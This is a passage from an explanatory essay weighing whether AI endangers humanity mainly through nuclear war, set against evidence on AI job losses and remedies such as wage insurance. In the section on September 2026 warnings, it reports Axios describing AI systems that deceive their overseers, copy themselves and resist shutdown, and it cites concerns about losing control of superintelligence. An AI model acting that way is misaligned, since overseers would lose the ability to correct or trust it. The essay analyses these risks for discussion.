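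The median survey participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it, and that Iran acquiring nuclear weapons would raise it by half. The median expert put the chance of each of these two events at 25 per cent by 2030, but the survey took place before the 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. Making missile submarines easier to detect is one of the main ways AI might weaken deterrence, but this possibility did not change the median forecast. However, participants who were more worried about nuclear war often mentioned new military technologies, so some of them may have had AI in mind.

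Participants also thought that adopting six policies together, including a secure crisis communications network and reviews of safeguards against accidental use, would roughly halve the risk. The median expert gave both the network and the reviews only a 15 per cent chance of adoption. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a summary of the same research, adds that participants considered a promise not to use nuclear weapons first relatively less important.

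In 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues reported the largest survey on AI, covering 2,778 researchers who had published in the field. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to advanced AI causing human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. These results are not directly comparable with those of the nuclear survey, because "similarly bad" is broader than extinction, and knowing how to build AI does not make someone a good judge of its long-term effects.

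### The warnings of September 2026

Public concern about extinction rose sharply in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported the warning and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

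Anderson points out that Hubinger's estimate is over three times what the tournament's AI experts gave for the whole century. If the risk is spread evenly over time, Hubinger's figure works out at about 1 per cent a year, more than 25 times the experts' figure of about 0.04 per cent.

Axios' account of what worries AI researchers does not include nuclear war. It describes people using AI to design biological weapons, launch cyberattacks or cripple infrastructure, as well as AI systems that deceive their overseers, copy themselves, resist being shut down or improve themselves faster than people can understand. A second Axios article adds chemical weapons. These are Axios' summaries, not lists by Coxon or Hubinger, and a system that escaped control could conceivably interfere with nuclear forces. Still, Hubinger's concern about controlling superintelligence is very different from a fear that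 AI will trigger a launch.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board that same week, was more cautious about the final outcome. He expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and wrote that "most people could die", which would not be extinction if the rest survived and recovered.

Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Even if he is right, nuclear weapons could still be the smaller threat to human existence, because a nuclear holocaust would probably leave survivors. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate of the risk from AI is 10 to 20 per cent, says anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

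### Putting numbers into the formula

The risk that AI causes extinction through nuclear war equals how much AI raises the chance of a large nuclear war, multiplied by the chance that such a war would end humanity. No one has measured either factor, but trying a range of values shows what they would have to be for the claim to hold.

The low and middle values below for the yearly chance of war come from the 2022 tournament. Its forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 work out at about 0.05 per cent a year for superforecasters and 0.11 per cent for experts. The high value comes from *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, which uses past close calls to estimate how long a civilisation with nuclear weapons on high alert might last, and puts the yearly hazard at roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent. The paper also finds that the danger appears to have fallen substantially since the Cold War, so 1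 per cent is pessimistic for today.

These estimates describe the real world, which already contains AI, so we must also estimate how much of the yearly risk would disappear without it. No survey provides this figure, and the shares of 5, 20 and 50 per cent are guesses. For the last factor, the middle and high values are the 2 and 7 per cent derived earlier from the tournament. The low value of 0.1 per cent reflects the view of someone who finds the evidence that some people would survive very convincing. The calculation covers the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 and assumes that the yearly risk stays the same.

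| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a large nuclear war, with AI | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Share of the yearly risk due to AI | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of such a war by 2100, with AI | 3.6% | 7.1% | 52% |
| Chance of such a war by 2100, without AI | 3.5% | 5.8% | 31% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 0.18 | 1.4 | 21 |
| Chance that the war causes extinction | 0.1% | 2% | 7% |
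| AI's contribution to extinction by this route | 0.0002%, or 1 in 560,000 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,600 | 1.5%, or 1 in 67 |

The high result is more than 8,000 times the low one, though a reasonable person might choose any of the values. Averaging the three results would not produce a best estimate, because the spread comes from different judgements, not repeated measurements.

In the middle case, the nuclear route adds 0.03 percentage points to the risk of extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' estimate for AI as a whole was about 14 times as high, and the experts' was about 100 times as high. With the chance of war unchanged, the nuclear route would reach the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent only if the war had about a 29 per cent chance of killing everyone, which is far higher than any of the famine models supports.

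The high case, by contrast, gives 1.5 per cent, which is about half of the AI experts' estimate but nearly four times the superforecasters'. Someone could therefore accept the claim if they think that nuclear war is fairly likely, that AI causes half of the risk, and that other dangers from AI are small. A person who shares Hubinger's view of superintelligence would reject it even with the high nuclear figures.

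Counting existential catastrophe instead of extinction would strengthen the claim somewhat, but it would also raise the risk estimates for pathogens and loss of control, since either could destroy civilisation without killing everyone.

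## Why job losses and nuclear catastrophe call for different responses

On the view that AI endangers humanity mainly through nuclear weapons, job losses are a different kind of problem, which governments can see coming and correct. Employers usually cut jobs over months or years. Statistical offices count the losses, and the parliaments, courts and tax offices that have to respond keep working. A nuclear war could destroy many of those institutions within a day.

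### Learning from mistakes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a version of this distinction in *Existential Risks* (2002). He separates "endurable" disasters, which people can recover from or learn to cope with, from "terminal" ones, which kill their victims or cripple them for good. He counts even major global recessions and a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, though he adds that this does not make them acceptable.

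People have learned to manage most dangers by trial and error. When a bridge collapses, engineers build the next one differently. Bostrom argues that this cannot work for existential risks, because there would be no chance to learn from the error. Toby Ord, another philosopher, makes a similar argument in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He defines "existential catastrophe" broadly, as any permanent loss of humanity's potential, so a single failure would be final. Governments would have to act before they had proof of the danger, which they rarely do.

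Nuclear war fits this argument imperfectly, because even a full war between the United States and Russia would probably leave survivors. Bostrom does not count a small exchange between India and Pakistan as an existential risk, but he does count all-out war, partly because nobody can be sure humanity would survive it. The case for prevention does not depend on extinction, though. The survivors of a war that killed three billion people might write excellent rules for warning software, but they could not reverse the deaths.

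Governments can also learn from near misses. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963 because messages had travelled so slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. This is a form of trial and error, but it works only if none of the errors leads to war.

| | Job losses from AI | Nuclear catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months or years, possibly faster in a recession | Hours for the explosions, years for the famine |
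| Scale | Millions of livelihoods, or far more if AI replaces most work | Millions to billions of lives |
| Reversibility | Income can return, but lost health and careers may not | Deaths are permanent, and rebuilding could take generations |
| Remedies | Insurance, retraining, public jobs and cash, even after the loss | Mostly prevention, with food reserves for survivors |

A government can therefore try a jobs programme, see it fail and replace it. It cannot treat a launch policy that way.

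### What has happened to jobs so far

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, yet unemployment fell to 4 per cent, according to Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026). Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because people left the workforce, which has shrunk by a million in a year. The rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it can miss those who lose their jobs and stop looking. Retirement and lower immigration can also shrink a workforce, so the decline of a million does not measure AI's effect.

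Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. There was no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent.

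Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The shortfall compared with keeping pace is:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

The gap for young workers was 15 per cent in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks in place of workers.

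Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused this. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. It is also smaller in national surveys than in their sample, which overrepresents large firms. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology companies.

In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that two years after the launch of ChatGPT, workers who used chatbots earned and worked about as much as similar workers who did not. Their paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, to official records of pay and hours. The estimates rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent. Young people's employment in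 exposed occupations had also fallen in Denmark, but firms that adopted chatbots did not account for the decline.

This comparison would miss an effect that reached every employer. A firm that had not adopted AI might still stop hiring trainees because it expected to need fewer of them. The Danish records also end in December 2024, so they don't cover the effects of the much more capable systems that followed.

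Studies of unemployment are just as hard to reconcile. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022 because people take longer to find new jobs, not because more of them lose their old ones. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) attributes about half of the overall decline in job finding since mid-2023 to less exposed workers, so AI cannot be the whole explanation. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no jump in American graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase over earlier summers.

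The largest estimate of missing jobs is also the least precise. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a calculation that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The researchers who made it caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

Together, these results suggest that AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but has not yet caused mass unemployment. They also show that AI's effect on jobs is hard to measure. Economists have millions of payroll records and still disagree about the cause, so a government that waited for them to agree could wait for years.

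### Whether the losses will stay slow

Job losses may not remain gradual. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Goldman economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically delayed automation-related layoffs until downturns. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman expects employers to keep hiring and firing few people for another year. Employment could therefore drop suddenly after calm figures in 2026.

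About 160 million people work in the United States, so one in 11 is about 14.5 million. The American economy lost nearly 9 million jobs over roughly two years in the recession that began in late 2007. If a third of Goldman's total came during a similar recession, job losses would be more than 50% higher.

Even a very fast loss of jobs leaves a government able to act. About 20 million American jobs disappeared in April 2020 as the pandemic closed businesses, and Congress had voted for larger unemployment payments the month before. Most of those jobs came back when businesses reopened, but a company that has automated its customer service has less reason to rehire the people who used to do it.

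### Unemployment insurance and wage insurance

Unemployment insurance works quickly because it already exists. Most American states replace part of a worker's former wages for up to 26 weeks, and Congress often extends this in recessions. The economists Joanne Hsu, David Matsa and Brian Melzer estimated in 2018 that such extensions prevented more than 1.3 million home foreclosures in the recession that began in 2007. But the system has failed under pressure. In 2020 some states' computer systems were so old that people waited weeks or months for their money.

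Its larger weakness is that it insures only people who have lost a job. The clearest sign of harm from AI so far is among young people who were not hired, and many of them have not worked long enough to qualify.

Wage insurance helps people who find new work at lower pay. The main American scheme was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. According to the New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics, it paid people aged 50 or over up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 a year could receive up to $5,000 a year.

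The age limit let researchers compare workers just old enough to qualify with workers just too young. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, found that eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the short run and earned more in total over the long run, largely because they spent less time out of work. This is some of the best evidence for any of these tools. But it comes from people around 50 who lost their jobs to trade, and a subsidy for accepting a worse job helps only if there are other jobs to take. It does little for someone whom AI has shut out of every similar occupation.

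### Retraining

Retraining is the remedy politicians mention most, and its record is mixed. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, examines more than 23 million records from the main American training programme between 2017 and 2023. It finds that participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation, and many returned to their old field. Their wages often rose, but part of the increase may have happened anyway as they recovered from an unusually bad year.

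Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job* (2025) describes more encouraging research by Karen Ni and others, which found benefits for displaced workers, even in occupations at risk of automation. The two findings are compatible because a course can help someone get a better-paid job that AI will threaten a few years later.

Trade Adjustment Assistance also offered training, but Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the programme failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for. Training does seem to have helped workers who got through the eligibility process. Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* cites newer data showing this benefit, contrary to what many people had long believed. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found that training and wage insurance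 may have had similar long-run effects on employment and earnings in Virginia.

AI could make the eligibility problem worse. Officials running a trade programme can check whether imports closed a factory, but it would be very hard to prove that AI was the reason a company never advertised a job.

### Taxes and transfers

If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, governments could tax the profits and pay people directly. The sums are large but affordable. Paying $12,000 a year to 14.5 million people would cost about $174 billion, well under 1 per cent of American GDP.

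Cash payments reduce poverty, with a modest effect on work. In an experiment that began in 2020, the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. The greater difficulty is sustaining the payments. American child poverty, on a measure that includes government benefits, fell to 5.2 per cent in 2021, when Congress temporarily expanded a tax credit for parents. It rose to 12.4 per cent the next year, after the expansion ended.

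Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, would rather preserve work than compensate people for losing it. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in care, education and public services. Workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions, while people who live on government payments depend on legislators to keep funding them. His proposal doesn't entirely remove that dependence, because a government can also cut public jobs.

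### Manageable does not mean harmless

These programmes are evidence that governments have tools against job losses, but not that they reliably use them. Congress let the authorisation for Trade Adjustment Assistance, including its wage insurance, lapse in 2022, just before AI became a common worry for office workers.

Some of the damage from job losses is also permanent if help comes late. Suppose two million workers each lose $20,000 a year and a government takes two years to act. It could later repay the $80 billion, with interest, but it could not make up for a lost home, a broken marriage or a missed start to a career. The economists Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who left university during a recession earned about 9 per cent less at first and took around ten years to catch up.

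Some workers who lose their jobs die earlier as a result. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter studied men with long service who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in Pennsylvania, mostly in the 1980s. Their death rate in the following year was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected, and a man who lost his job at 40 could expect to live 1 to 1.5 years less. If 14.5 million people each lost one year of life, the total would equal the deaths of about 360,000 people who had 40 years left to live, several times the number killed at Hiroshima. This estimate is probably too high for AI, because the men in the study lost unusually good jobs in a declining region, but it shows how much harm job losses could do without threatening humanity's existence.

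### Could the replacement of workers become permanent?

A more fundamental objection is that economic replacement might eventually become irreversible. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without any war, sudden takeover or plot. Their reasoning about the economy and the state runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American GDP, and states rely on citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers.
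2. Competition pushes companies to replace people with AI as soon as it does the work better or more cheaply. Those that refuse lose business to those that don't.
3. As income moves from wages to the owners of AI, people lose the power to strike or to influence companies through what they buy. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to voters.
4. Companies use their new wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder for people to reverse the change.

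People might remain rich while losing control over where the economy was going. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford basic necessities, even in an economy that appears to be booming. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction. Relative disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe only in Ord's broader sense.

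If this argument is right, trial and error would work for job losses only while people still had the power to correct their mistakes. The danger is that they could lose that power without noticing, because growth figures could look excellent at the time. Unemployment benefits would not help much, because they could keep people comfortable while their influence disappeared.

The argument depends on AI replacing nearly all human work, not just a tenth of it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one, noting that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress since 2025 has made that assumption easier to believe, but the labour market is still very far from what the argument requires. In the ADP sample, employment has grown even in the most exposed occupations. Oil-rich states offer a partial test of the argument's third step, since some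 collect little tax from their citizens. Many are undemocratic, which supports the argument, though several also pay their citizens generously. Unlike a fully automated state, however, they still need human soldiers and officials.

Gradual disempowerment is therefore a serious exception to the rule that job losses are reversible, but there would be years to prevent it. Governments could watch for warning signs such as a steady fall in labour's share of income, and give citizens a stake in AI companies before the public's bargaining power declined. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but governments would have time to look for one, which they would not have after a missile warning.

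### Unemployment in nuclear-armed states

Mass unemployment might also make nuclear war more likely, in which case the two problems would not be separate. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI could worsen other existential risks. This position paper proposes ways this could happen but leaves their likelihood to future research.

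The first link, from economic crisis to political extremism, has some historical support. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 democracies since 1870 and found that the far-right vote share rose by about 30 per cent on average after a financial crisis. Ordinary recessions had no comparable effect, so the kind of crisis seems to matter as well as the number of people out of work.

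The next step in the argument, that unrest at home leads to war abroad, has weaker support. Political scientists have long tested whether leaders start conflicts to distract voters from domestic trouble, and their results are mixed. The most relevant case is the collapse of the Soviet Union, which left tens of thousands of warheads spread over several new states while Russia's economy shrank by about 40 per cent. Nobody used a nuclear weapon, but this is only one case, and the United States paid to help secure the warheads, which a hostile rival might not do today.

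There appears to be no direct evidence that unemployment caused by AI would raise the risk of nuclear war, but even a small effect would matter. If ten years of mass unemployment raised the yearly chance of a large nuclear war from an assumed 0.5 per cent to 0.55 per cent, the chance over the decade would rise by about half a percentage point. That possibility is enough to justify including unemployment in research on nuclear risk, but it adds little to the already strong case for helping unemployed people.

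### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think the attention paid to extinction is itself a problem. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the British House of Lords considered fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

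*Big bang, low bar* answers the editorial with a basic principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it does not show that the discussion has no drawbacks.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk change what people worry about. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated various risks. The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate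 harms. Every group considered immediate harms more likely than a catastrophe.

One result in the second experiment suggested the opposite. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

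The ratings also let people worry about every risk at once, whereas parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Another version of the complaint is that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment in AI, which then draws attention away from the people AI harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of this argument and suggests a simpler explanation for why investment in AI and fear of it rose together, which is that ChatGPT increased both. More investment would also not necessarily lead people to neglect present harms.

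Newer research suggests that campaigners worried about extinction might be more persuasive if they talked about jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests on 1,063 people, public concern rose when messages dealt with nearby harms such as disruption to work, relationships and mental health. The study did not test whether concern about jobs leads people to support nuclear safeguards. A voter angry about layoffs may want a tax on AI companies but have no opinion about launch-on-warning nuclear policies.

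Efforts to address job losses and nuclear risk probably compete only modestly for resources. Labour ministries design wage insurance and defence ministries run warning systems, so they mostly need different experts. Legislators' time is scarcer than money, since some of the most useful nuclear measures, such as giving up launch on warning, would cost very little.
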